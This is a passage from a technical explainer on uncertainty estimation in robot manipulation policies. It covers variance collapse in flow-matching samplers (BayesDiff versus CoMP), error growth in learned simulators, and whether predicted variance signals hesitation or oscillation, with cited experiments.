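In the proof, each step adds at most σ²max/T² to the variance, so T steps add at most σ²max/T. Later steps can amplify the variance from earlier ones, but a single step multiplies it by at most (1 + L/T)², and the product of T such factors is at most e^(2L), however large T is. The bound on the total variance therefore still shrinks as T grows. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also show that keeping all the covariances within the chunk leaves the bound unchanged.

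The bound describes how fast the collapse happens, but it is a poor guide to the size of the variance. In the example with s = 0.1, L is about 5 and the bound at 100 steps is roughly 250, while the rule gives 0.0009.

Adding independent variances can be correct in some samplers. Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each step, with a variance proportional to δ instead of δ². Over T steps, these variances add up to a fixed amount, and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues show that this part of the variance does not collapse. The Euler sampler in flow matching adds no such noise. Every step after the starting noise is drawn is deterministic, so the only remaining uncertainty is the observer's uncertainty about the network's errors.

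### One set of weights from start to finish

The theorem is about BayesDiff, a method Kou and colleagues published in 2024 for image-generating diffusion models. BayesDiff estimates how much the result would change if the network had slightly different weights that fit the training data about equally well. This is a form of epistemic uncertainty and a different quantity from LM-X's variance output.

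BayesDiff uses a Laplace approximation to find which other weights would fit the training data. Training has found the weights with the lowest loss, and the curvature of the loss around them shows how far each weight could move before the fit gets worse. Where the loss is flat, a weight could have many values and still fit the data. The approximation describes the plausible weights with a bell curve, usually only for the network's last layer because the full calculation takes too much computation.

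For any given state, this bell curve implies a variance for the velocity. BayesDiff carries that variance through the sampler, averaging over the possible weights anew at each step. This amounts to using a different network at every step, whereas a robot uses the same weights throughout. If those weights make the velocity too high at one step, they will probably make it too high at the next.

The remedy of Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), carries one more quantity along: the covariance C between the state and the weights. Take a single uncertain weight with variance ω², and suppose that moving it by one unit changes the velocity by h. With P as the variance of the state, each step updates

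new C = (1 + δJ) C + δhω²

new P = (1 + δJ)² P + 2δh(1 + δJ) C + δ²h²ω²

BayesDiff lacks the middle term in the second line. This term is large when the error already in the state and the error about to enter come from the same weight. In the full method, h differs from step to step, so errors at distant steps can be less closely related than those at neighbouring ones.

For the network with the constant error, J is 0, h is 1 and ω² is 0.04. Four steps then give the following variances.

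| After step | Unrelated errors | Same weight throughout (CoMP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |

CoMP ends at 0.04, the square of the actual error, regardless of the number of steps. In general, its bound is e^(2L)σ²max, which is the earlier bound without the division by T.

The method has two versions, both adapted from Kalman filters, which engineers use to track moving objects. CoMP-EKF computes the slopes directly. CoMP-UKF sends a set of chosen points through each step and measures how they spread, which also captures some of the curvature that a straight-line approximation misses.

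### How large the collapse is in practice

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compared both methods with a direct calculation on a simple artificial distribution with two clusters. They drew 4,000 sets of weights from the bell curve, ran the whole generation with each set from the same starting noise, and measured the spread of the results. At 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance was 1/46 of this reference, and it halved each time the number of steps doubled. CoMP's variance was within 1% of the reference.

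They then trained small policies to lift an object, move a can, and assemble a square nut, three tasks from robomimic, which provides simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Each policy generated 16 actions in 50 Euler steps. For 150 observations per task, they computed a reference from 6,000 sets of weights. BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of the reference variance, depending on the task, and both versions of CoMP came within 0.2% of it. BayesDiff also misjudged which errors within a chunk are correlated. On a measure of these correlations, its discrepancy was 13 to 16 times the reference value, while CoMP's was within 10% of that value.

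The collapse also affected the ranking, which matters more for an alarm. For each task, the team took the ten observations with the highest reference variance and the ten with the lowest, then checked whether each method ranked them at the same end. BayesDiff ranked at most 40% of them correctly, and some observations moved from its most certain group to its most uncertain as the number of steps changed between 50, 100, 200 and 400. Adding the covariances within the chunk raised the share to at most 53%. CoMP ranked 77% to 93% correctly and misplaced the same few observations at every step count.

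An unstable ranking can affect training. In another experiment, the team used the variance to select demonstrations for further training of SmolVLA, a small VLA. Compared with random selection, BayesDiff raised the average success rate by 2.7 percentage points when the sampler took ten steps, but lowered it by 2.9 points when it took fifty. The gain from CoMP-UKF stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points.

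The reference in these comparisons is an approximation. It includes only uncertainty about the last layer, and only to the extent that a bell curve describes it. CoMP's 0.2% therefore measures how closely a single calculation reproduces the result of thousands of generations, not how closely the variance matches the robot's actual errors.

CoMP is also slow. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, CoMP-UKF took 1.85 seconds per decision with π₀.₅ and chunks of 70 numbers, and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA and chunks of 350 numbers. BayesDiff took just under a second in both cases. CoMP-UKF sends two points through each step for every number in the chunk, plus one more, so a chunk of 420 numbers needs 841 points. These delays are too long for a robot that replans every second, but they would not matter when someone is choosing training data overnight.

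### What carries over to LM-X

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues did not test LM-X, and their theorem concerns uncertainty about weights, which LM-X does not estimate. But the recursion has the same form in LM-X, which also adds δ² times a variance at each step, starts from zero, and has no term for correlations between steps. The proof requires only that the velocity variance have an upper limit, whatever its source. LM-X leaves a positive term out of Var(v), but this cannot raise the total, so the same argument applies.

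The example with the perfect network shows the same collapse for the kind of variance that LM-X learns. In that example, the velocity variance comes from not knowing which action a demonstrator would have chosen. That choice stays the same throughout the generation, so treating it as new at each step is as wrong as treating the weights as new.

LM-X cannot directly use CoMP's remedy, however. A bell curve over weights determines how the errors at any two steps are related, because both come from the same weights. A variance output gives only the size of the error at each step. Adding standard deviations instead of variances would assume the opposite extreme, that all errors point the same way. In the example, the total would then no longer collapse as the steps get finer, but it would approach π²s²/4, which is 0.025 for s = 0.1 and two and a half times too large. A correct total would need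 an estimate of the correlation between steps, which neither UA-Flow nor LM-X learns.

In UA-Flow, Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman mixed real images with noise up to a given flow time, had the model generate the rest, and checked how often the original values lay within the model's 95% intervals. They report the average of (0.95 − 1)² for values inside the interval and (0.95 − 0)² for values outside, from which the share inside can be calculated. About 89% of the values were inside when generation began at τ = 0.9, 64% when it began at τ = 0.7, and only 47% at τ = 0.5. BayesDiff scored 0.9025 at all three starting points, which is the score for intervals that never contain the original value.

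UA-Flow's intervals were therefore too narrow, and the problem got worse as generations got longer. Treating the steps as unrelated would produce this pattern, although errors in the predicted velocity variance could also contribute. After the researchers adjusted the variances using 500 other images, close to 95% of the values lay inside the intervals at all three starting points. Someone with held-out demonstrations could presumably do the same for a robot, as long as the sampler's settings stayed fixed.

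A variance that is too small can still rank chunks usefully. In a small test with Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman stopped any rollout in which a chunk's propagated variance exceeded a threshold. Without the threshold, 62.7% of 1,000 rollouts succeeded. A threshold of 0.005 stopped 29% of the rollouts, and 66.8% of the rest succeeded. A threshold of 0.001 left only 122 rollouts, of which 91% succeeded. The ranking contained some information about success, but the lower threshold avoided most failures only by giving up most of the successes too.

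For LM-X, the same reasoning makes U_t a relative measure. If the variance is too small by a constant factor, a threshold set from successful rollouts is too small by the same factor, so an alarm can work without a correct error bar. But the threshold applies only to the step count used to set it. In the one-number example, going from ten Euler steps to four to speed up the robot raises the total by about 30% for s = 0.1 and about 70% for s = 0.2, although the demonstrations and the network are unchanged.

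## How does uncertainty grow when a model predicts further into the future?

When a model uses its own predictions as inputs, its uncertainty can level off, grow steadily or grow faster and faster, depending on whether later steps shrink or magnify earlier errors. A new camera image stops this growth because the next prediction can start from the observed scene instead of a predicted one. But the image does not correct errors in the gripper's position, so a policy that replans every second can predict a small variance each time and still drift into failure.

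A model predicts where the bread will be in a tenth of a second, then uses that prediction to work out where it will be a tenth of a second later. Each step predicts a later moment, unlike the Euler steps in the last section, which all happen before the robot moves and together produce one chunk.

### Ten steps of a linear system

Let x be the error in the predicted position of the bread, in millimetres. Suppose each prediction multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor a and adds a new, unrelated error w with mean zero and variance q:

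x′ = ax + w

The variance then changes from V to a²V + q at each step. Starting from zero, after n steps it is

Vₙ = q(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2n−2))

If a is between −1 and 1, the terms shrink and the variance approaches q/(1 − a²). If a = 1, every term is 1, so the variance grows linearly, as nq. If a is above 1, the latest terms dominate and the variance grows exponentially. With q = 1 mm², the variances are as follows.

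| Step | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 84.9 |

The first column is like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which ends up in the same place even if the model's estimate of its starting position is slightly wrong. The last column is like a pencil balanced on its tip, where a small error at the start grows. The three systems are identical after one step, so a test of one-step accuracy could not distinguish them.

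### When the same error returns at every step

Now suppose the model always overestimates how far the bread slides, and adds the same error b each time. These errors cannot cancel, and after n steps they add up to

b(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1))

| a | Typical error after ten steps, unrelated errors of 1 mm | Error after ten steps, same 1 mm error each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 mm | 4.5 mm |
| 1 | 3.2 mm | 10 mm |
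| 1.2 | 9.2 mm | 26 mm |

At a = 1, the square of the repeated error is 100 mm², but a monitor that adds variances would calculate 10 mm² because it treats the errors as independent. The same mistake caused the collapse described in the last section.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tried both assumptions. They trained five networks on resampled versions of the same data, each predicting a mean and a variance for the next state of a simulated robot. To evaluate a plan, they used the networks to predict the paths of 20 copies of the robot. In TS1, each copy switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout. If a is 1 and the networks differ only in their bias, which has a variance of 1 mm² across networks, the variance after ten steps is 10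 mm² with TS1 and 100 mm² with TS∞.

TS∞ also separates aleatoric uncertainty (the spread among copies that follow the same network) from epistemic uncertainty (the differences between the networks' averages). In the experiments, however, the method for carrying uncertainty forward mattered much less than the choice of model. One likely reason is that the controller executed only the first action of each plan and then planned again from the robot's new state, so errors late in a plan had little effect.

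If the aim is to imitate the real world, switching networks at every step can also make the spread too large. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that disagreement between networks then enters the simulated motion as if it were real randomness, which spoils the data for training a policy. Their method, Infoprop, removes the disagreement from the motion, keeps a running total of the information lost to model error, and stops the simulation when the loss is too high. The running total is the part of the method most relevant to a warning signal.

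### Measured growth in a learned simulator

A real system has no single a, but its counterpart can be measured. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured it for networks that predict the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times per simulated second. Singh started two copies of a network from almost identical internal states, gave them the same joint commands, and measured how fast the gap between them changed.

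Networks trained to predict a single step had an error growth rate of +0.61 per second (a = 1.012 per step), which more than triples an error in two seconds. Networks trained on eight steps of their own predictions had a rate of −0.43 per second (a = 0.991), which shrinks an error to 42% of its size in the same time. Compared with the eight-step networks, the single-step networks had 14% less error one step ahead but 2.6 times as much at 100 steps.

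A prediction can still be poor when the gap is shrinking. Of the 17 simulators in Singh's main comparison that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below. The same can happen in the linear example, where with a = 0.8, a 10 mm error added at each step builds up until the total levels off at 50 mm.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave their simulator of the same robot five output heads and used the heads' disagreement to estimate its uncertainty. They found that this estimate "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" as the simulator runs on its own predictions. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model and confirmed this for ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between estimated uncertainty and error over 100 steps. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities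 grow with time, but it was still 0.42 when Singh held the simulated run and the step fixed.

The disagreement greatly underestimated the size of the errors. To cover 68% of them, as one standard deviation should, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after a hundred, so no single correction factor works for both.

Singh traces part of the problem to errors the heads share. Each head has 89% of its parameters in common with the others, so a mistake in the shared part doesn't show up as disagreement between their predictions. The simulator also averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all the heads. The disagreement at step 100 therefore measures only how much their predictions differ for that one step, starting from the same imagined history. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard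 deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Each head also outputs a variance of its own, and this failed for a different reason. The released code does not use the Gaussian loss. It draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and takes the squared error of the sample, which on average is

(μ − y)² + σ²

Without a log term, the loss is lowest at σ = 0, whatever the data look like. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. Li and colleagues had taken the low values as a sign that the robot's surroundings contain little randomness. LM-X's printed loss includes the log term.

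### Summing the variance since the last image

A robot can use accumulated variance to decide when to take a new image. *Learning a Generative Transition Model for Uncertainty-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (Berscheid, Meißner and Kröger, 2021) describes an early example, a robot that empties a bin. The camera is on the robot's arm, so each image takes time. The robot takes one depth image and grasps or pushes something. A network then predicts what the bin looks like now, and the robot chooses its next grasp from the predicted image.

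The network generates 20 versions of each prediction, and their spread gives a variance for every pixel. The computer adds these variances over all actions since the last real image and resets the total to zero when the robot takes a new image. This sum is the a = 1 case with unrelated errors, an assumption the team states explicitly.

Uncertain pixels matter only if they affect a grasp. A second network, M, rates possible grasps, and the team estimates the variance of a rating as

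Σᵢ (∂M/∂sᵢ)² Vᵢ

where sᵢ is the value of pixel i and Vᵢ its accumulated variance. The sum ignores correlations between pixels. The robot favours grasps whose rating is high even after a deduction for uncertainty, and takes a new image once the uncertainty passes a threshold.

Over 1,080 attempts, the success rate fell from 98.7% directly after an image to about 90% after three predicted steps. A grasp took 6.5 seconds and an image took 2.5 seconds, so the team calculated that about 3.2 steps per image would be fastest and set the threshold to match. In a two-minute test with small cubes, moved one at a time, the success rate dropped from 97% to 94%, but the robot went from 384 to 492 picks per hour.

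The threshold came from measured success rates, so the summed variance did not have to be right in absolute terms. The robot may not have needed a variance at all. It was compared with a robot that takes an image before every grasp, but one that takes an image before every third grasp might have done just as well. Singh compared a different signal, a score for physically inconsistent predictions, with a fixed schedule. Resetting a simulator to the true state whenever the score raised an alarm left 10.1% more error than resetting it the same number of times on the schedule.

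*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reports better results from an uncertainty threshold than from a fixed limit on the number of prediction steps. While training a simulator of the ANYmal D robot, the team ended each chain of predictions when the disagreement between five heads became too large. Compared with 32-step chains, this used 72% fewer predicted steps and reduced the error at 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Eight-step chains used 66% fewer predicted steps, but their error at 160 steps was 0.458. The team did not test a schedule that lengthens the chains as training progresses, so here too, some of the benefit might come from the timing alone.

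### Choosing among imagined futures

*UF-RNN* (Hiruma, Ito and Ogata, 2025) uses predicted variance to influence a robot's movements, and tests this on doors that look the same but open in different ways, by pushing, pulling or sliding. The network predicts the next camera features and joint angles ten times a second, each with a mean and a variance, and the robot moves to the predicted angles. A hidden state, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step, carries information about what has happened so far.

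Before each movement, the computer makes five copies of the hidden state and adds random noise to each, with more noise if the last predicted variance was high. It runs every copy up to ten steps into the future, feeding the predictions back as inputs. It then continues with the copy whose variance falls the most between now and the end of its run. *Adaptive Motion Generation Using Uncertainty-Driven Foresight Prediction* (Hiruma, Ito and Ogata, 2024) describes an earlier, short version of the method that chose the copy with the lowest final variance. If one copy's variance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the newer rule chooses the first, although the second ends with lower variance.

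UF-RNN's value at the end of an imagined future is the network's variance for a single step from that point, without the variance from earlier steps added in. The disagreement in Li and colleagues' simulator is a similar single-step measure. UF-RNN's value estimates how ambiguous that moment would be, but not how far the imagined future may already have diverged from the real one.

In simulation, the team trained the network on five successful demonstrations per door type and ran 30 trials for each saved version. UF-RNN succeeded in about 80% of trials. The same network without imagined futures rarely learned more than one or two of the three motions reliably. With random noise but no selection, it sometimes learned all three.

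On a real arm, with only push and pull doors, UF-RNN and the version with random noise both succeeded in nearly every trial. When a person held a pull door shut for a few seconds, UF-RNN's arm tried some short pushes before going back to pulling, while the other version mostly kept pulling. This was a demonstration without success rates, so it is weak evidence that the selection helps on real robots.

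Hiruma and colleagues call the uncertainty about the door epistemic. In the sense used so far, it is mostly aleatoric, because the demonstrations contain three different motions for the same view. More demonstrations would not reveal how the next door opens, but pushing it would. A robot can therefore resolve some uncertainty that no amount of training data removes by touching something and observing the result.

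### What a new image resets

Berscheid and colleagues treat a new image as perfect and set the variance to zero. If the image has an error variance R of its own, and the prediction has variance V, the best combination of the two has variance

VR/(V + R)

After ten steps at a = 1, V is 10 mm². An image with R = 1 reduces V to 0.9 mm², but a partly blocked view with R = 7 reduces it only to 4.1 mm². A model that uses R = 1 for the blocked view would give it far too much weight.

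Limoyo and colleagues showed what this does to a real arm. Their model predicts a compressed state of ten numbers with a linear rule, and each prediction step adds the same variance. Only R changes with the image. They divide its usual value by

log(1 + L̄/L)

where L is the reconstruction error of the current image and L̄ the average in training. An image with ten times the average error gets about seven times the variance of an average one. The team had the arm move towards a goal for 24 steps of half a second, and artificially covered some of the images. With a constant R, the arm moved erratically and could not stay at the goal. With the varying R, it reached the goal and stayed there. The erratic motion came from trusting bad images, so the experiment says little about variance that builds up during prediction.

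Losing images altogether is worse if a is above 1. Suppose each image fails to arrive with probability p. The chance of losing n in a row is pⁿ, during which the variance grows by a factor of about a^(2n). The average variance therefore contains terms of size (pa²)ⁿ and stays finite only if pa² is less than 1. For a = 1.2, it stays finite even if the robot loses up to 69% of its images. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) states the general result that unstable linear systems have such a critical rate.

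Most policies get their images reliably and replan often, so uncertainty about where things are has little time to build up. LM-X's running variance also restarts with every chunk, so U_t contains nothing from earlier chunks, even though the robot's real position carries over. Suppose each chunk leaves the gripper 1 mm further left than the demonstrators would have, and the policy never corrects this. After ten chunks the gripper is 10 mm off and may miss the bread. The predicted variance can still be an accurate 1 mm² for every chunk, so an alarm would have no rise to detect.

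The linear rule also applies here, but *a* is now the fraction of an existing deviation that remains after each chunk. If the policy removes a fifth of the deviation each time, *a* is 0.8 and the drift levels off at 5 mm. If the policy corrects nothing, the drift grows until the images look unlike anything in the training data. The predicted variance may or may not rise at that point.

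## Does predicted variance rise when a robot hesitates or oscillates?

In Lou and colleagues' published recordings, LM-X's variance rises while a gripper wavers and falls once it commits. This would make sense if the gripper wavers because the demonstrators made different choices at that point. But a robot can also shake or stall when its next command is not in doubt. A few recordings also can't show how often high variance and hesitation occur together.

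### Redrawing the choice

Suppose a share p of the demonstrators gripped the bread from the side and the rest from above, with the two grips a distance d apart. The variance of the demonstrated position is

p(1 − p)d²

If a policy reproduces these shares and chooses afresh with every chunk, two successive chunks aim at different grips with probability

2p(1 − p)

Predicted variance and the share of replans that change the grip are both zero when all demonstrators use the same grip, and largest when they split evenly between two. With an even split, half of all replans change the grip, and with a 90/10 split, 18% do. These figures apply only while the arm is about equally far from both grips. Once it has clearly moved toward one, the model usually keeps that grip, because the next image shows which one the arm is approaching.

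*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) warns that executing only a short part of each chunk of predicted actions makes jumps between options more likely. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the jerk in π₀.₅'s motion on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, when the model predicts 50 actions at a time and executes ten. The jerk was 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 inside them. Switching between options would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary corrections after a new image.

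*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. In a simple simulated task, a policy had to get past an obstacle by one of two demonstrated routes. When the starting positions varied widely and the policy replanned at every step, it switched routes 1.38 times per episode and succeeded in 74.4% of episodes. Yang then relaxed the rule for when the policy commits to one route for the rest of the episode, without retraining the network. Switches fell to 0.35 per episode and success rose to 91.2%.

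Most of the wavering disappeared even though the network's probabilities were still split almost evenly between the routes. Yang chose the new rule using the same task, so the result may overstate the rule's benefit, but it suggests that uncertainty about the route causes oscillation mainly when the policy keeps resampling its choice.

### Waiting to close the gripper

Robots often hesitate over when to act. Suppose that at each replan the policy closes the gripper with probability p and otherwise keeps hovering. It needs 1/p replans on average to close the gripper. If 1 stands for closed and 0 for open, the variance of the gripper command is p(1 − p).

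| Chance of closing at each replan | Average number of replans needed | Variance of the command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

Predicted variance is lowest during the longest waits, because at every replan the policy assigns nearly all probability to keeping the gripper open. A brief hesitation between equally likely actions should be easy to detect from its higher variance.

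*CoachSI* (2026) reports that once a policy had stalled in a long kitchen task, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. If those steps contained 32 replans, each with the same independent chance of resuming progress, that chance would be about 0.1% and the variance about 0.001. The policies did have the necessary skills, since the robots completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often when the task instruction was replaced with one for that step alone.

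### What survives the Euler steps

The variance of LM-X's finished command may be low even when the demonstrators split evenly. In the earlier example of two equally common grips at −0.5 and 0.5, with a perfect network, ten Euler steps and a starting noise of 1, the running variance climbs to 0.021 after seven steps. It falls to 0.00005 after nine, because by then the generation is heading firmly for the grip at 0.5.

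If the starting noise is 0.1, close to the border between the grips, the running variance after nine steps is 0.33. The camera image and the demonstrations are the same in both cases. (The tenth step multiplies the running variance by about −1, the fault described earlier, so nine steps give the clearer comparison.)

In this example, LM-X's rule leaves out most of the variance due to the choice between the grips, which is the purpose of setting the starting variance to zero. Some variance would remain in practice, because real demonstrations vary around each grip and a real network makes mistakes. The theory alone doesn't determine whether U_t, the average variance of the finished command, rises at a decision.

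### Shaking without doubt

Delay can make a robot oscillate even if its policy is perfectly certain. Suppose the gripper is 10 mm to the right of its target, and the policy always commands a movement that cancels the offset it sees. With an up-to-date image, one movement is enough. If the image is one step old, the offset goes

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, …

and never settles. Every command is the right answer to the image, so demonstrators who saw that image would all agree, and the variance would be zero.

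Delays also make real policies less accurate. *Imagination Needs the Right History*, a 2026 comparison of policies for two-handed manipulation, measures how far the policies' predicted hand positions were from recorded ones. For one policy, a delay of two frames raised the average error of the actions the robot would execute from 11.7 mm to 15.0 mm. For another, a delay of five frames raised it from 12.2 mm to 19.0 mm. The predicted chunks were the same with and without the delay, which changed only the row at which the robot would start executing them.

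The motor controller is another possible cause. Many policies output target positions, and a controller turns these into torques:

torque = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × speed

The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper. With a stiff spring and too little damping, the joint overshoots and swings back, even if the target stays still.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies on nearly identical motions, converting the commands to suit each combination of the controller gains K_p and K_d. The policies succeeded most often with soft, strongly damped controllers. The gains affect how easy the commands are to learn as well as how the joints respond, so shaking doesn't account for all of the difference in success. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) offers a theory of how fixed gains change the way prediction errors spread during a rollout.

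A robot can also oscillate even though each of its decisions is confident. *The Irrational Machine* gives the example of a planner that chooses a short, risky corridor until a warning cue raises the weight it puts on risk, and then chooses a longer, safer route. If the weight keeps drifting up and down, the robot keeps turning around. At any moment the planner ranks one route clearly above the other, so there is no spread between options to measure.

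A network's predicted uncertainty can be low even where demonstrators' choices varied. In one of Yang's simulated tasks, the robot had to align an object by pushing it from the inside or the outside. A simple predictor using the scene guessed the demonstrator's choice correctly 52.1% of the time, barely better than the 50.0% from always guessing the more common option. Yet the median uncertainty of Yang's network at this decision was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each demonstration had its own object layout, so the network may have learned to link each layout with one choice. The same could happen with a VLA, because two of its training demonstrations rarely share the same camera image.

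### The bread and the basket

LM-X's most detailed example of hesitation comes from a simulated task in which two arms put bread in a basket. Lou and colleagues show the predicted variance alongside eight moments of the rollout. The variance is low while the gripper approaches the bread directly, rises when the gripper oscillates between its current pose and a pose from which it could grasp, and falls once the gripper closes.

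At the basket, the variance is again low while the arm lines up, spikes when the gripper hesitates to let go, and falls after the release. The other arm also has low variance on a clear approach and high variance when it hesitates. The peaks are therefore not tied to one joint or to a fixed time in the task.

The gripper in this recording wavered between staying where it was and going ahead, rather than between two grips. This resembles the example of when to close the gripper. The peaks suggest that at least some of this kind of uncertainty remains after the Euler steps.

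Lou and colleagues also compare failed and successful rollouts from RoboTwin2.0, the simulated benchmark that includes the bread task. The variance for one or both arms spiked repeatedly in the failed rollouts, but was lower and smoother in the successful ones after an initial rise. They suggest that a peak in one arm's variance may indicate a local problem with a grasp or placement, and that simultaneous peaks may indicate poor coordination. These interpretations would help an operator decide where to look, but the team did not test them.

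Rollout length could explain some of the difference in the number of variance spikes between failures and successes. A robot stops once it succeeds, but if it is failing it often keeps trying until time runs out, which leaves more time for spikes. Comparing spikes per second would be fairer than comparing spikes per rollout.

To establish the link, someone would have to sort moments into four groups.

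| | Variance peaks | Variance stays low |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot hesitates or oscillates** | shown in the bread recording | not counted |
| **Robot moves normally** | not counted | shown in the bread recording |

The two uncounted groups matter most. If the variance also peaks at every ordinary grasp, the peaks in the bread recording are weak evidence of a link with hesitation. Lou and colleagues did not have people label hesitation independently of the variance, and they report no correlation between the two across episodes. In their larger tests, they examined the size of action errors and the timing of alarms before failures.

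### Is contact where the options are?

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, examined the velocities π₀.₅ predicts from many noise draws in LIBERO. As the arm approached a mug, the paths from these draws ran almost straight to one tight cluster of actions. At the start of the grasp, the paths curved and split into separate groups. The team found that multiple options appeared mostly near physical contact, when the policy had to decide "if and when" to close the gripper. This supports the explanation for the bread recording, but the evidence is pictures of selected moments, without a count.

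Rao and colleagues also covered one wrist camera on a real two-armed robot mid-task. The arm with the covered camera largely stalled while the other kept working. Their uncertainty score, which measures how much the velocity changes during generation, rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095 for the stalled arm and barely moved for the other. In a second rollout they covered the other camera, and the pattern reversed.

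Here the researchers caused the stall themselves, and the other arm served as a comparison at the same moment. But the missing view could have caused both the stall and the higher score, so the result does not show that stalls in general raise uncertainty. Rao and colleagues did find that many false alarms in successful rollouts came from temporary stalls and repeated attempts.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, found nearly the opposite pattern. To speed up slow demonstrations, they trained a policy, sampled many actions from it for each recorded moment, and measured the spread. The spread was low during precise work such as picking up an object and high during casual movement through free air. They sped up the high-spread stretches more than the low-spread ones, and policies trained on the result still worked well. One type of policy succeeded in an average of 74% of attempts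 across the eleven simulated tasks, compared with 70% at the original speed and 62% when it simply ran twice as fast.

The two findings may be compatible. There are many ways to cross an empty table and few ways to place the fingers around a mug, so the spread in position should shrink near contact, but the time at which the gripper closes may still vary. An average over all action dimensions, like U_t, combines variance in position with variance in the gripper command. Which one dominates probably depends on the task and on how the gripper command is scaled in the data. This matters for an alarm because high variance in free air is often harmless, while variance during a real hesitation near the object may start from a low baseline.

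### Giving extra weight to shaky moments

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds oscillation into an uncertainty score. It uses OpenVLA, which splits the range of each of its seven action numbers into 256 bins and outputs a probability for each bin. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the policy is about that number. Unlike LM-X's variance, this entropy doesn't have to be propagated through Euler steps.

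Averaging the entropy over a whole rollout can hide a short spike. Suppose a failed rollout of 300 steps has an entropy of 1 except for 30 consecutive steps at 3, and a successful rollout has an entropy of 1.3 throughout. The averages are 1.2 and 1.3, so the successful rollout looks riskier. Tang and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window and take the highest value. With a 30-step window, the failed rollout scores 3 and the successful one scores 1.3.

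To account for oscillation, the method checks whether each action number has changed sign since the previous step. OpenVLA's movement commands are displacements, so a sign change means the direction has reversed. The method multiplies the entropy by α if the sign has changed and by 1 − α if it has not. With α = 0.9, the entropy gets nine times as much weight when the sign changes as when it stays the same.

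They tested this on four LIBERO suites, with ten tasks per suite and 50 rollouts per task. They used half of the rollouts for tuning and half for testing. OpenVLA succeeded on 54.2% to 79.6% of rollouts, depending on the suite. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

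| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Average with oscillation weight | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Highest 70-step window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest 60-step window with oscillation weight | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Window, oscillation and action weights tuned per suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

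The windows account for most of the improvement. The oscillation weight alone adds between 0.002 and 0.040 to the average. Combined with a slightly shorter window, it adds 0.039 on LIBERO-10 and at most 0.011 on the other suites.

When Tang and colleagues tuned all the settings automatically, the oscillation weight α came out at 0.95 for Spatial and LIBERO-10 and 0.05 for Object and Goal, which are the limits of the range they searched. On Object and Goal, the best setting found therefore gave entropy during reversals one-nineteenth the weight of entropy during steady motion. This is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that oscillation is a strong indicator of failure. The settings tuned on Spatial, with α = 0.95, also worked almost as well on Object (0.780) as Object's own settings, and slightly better on Goal (0.819) than Goal's own. The oscillation weight probably matters little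 on those two suites.

Rollout length could inflate the window scores, since a longer rollout has more windows and so more chances of a high maximum. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the highest single-step entropy would also benefit from it, yet that score did worse than the plain average. Successful rollouts also have brief, harmless spikes. On LIBERO-10, the best windows covered 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, so the useful signal was a sustained rise.

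These results concern failure prediction and do not show whether entropy is higher when the robot reverses direction, which the team could have checked with the same data. Another weakness is that the sign rule counts every change of sign as a full reversal, even when a gripper is hovering almost motionless and receiving tiny commands that alternate around zero.

### Measuring hesitation directly

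A proper test requires measures of hesitation and oscillation that do not use the predicted variance. Four such measures are easy to compute from a robot's logs.

| Measure | How to compute it | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | changes of direction per second, ignoring very small movements | following a moving object |
| Dwell time | seconds spent slowly near the object without opening or closing the gripper | careful alignment |
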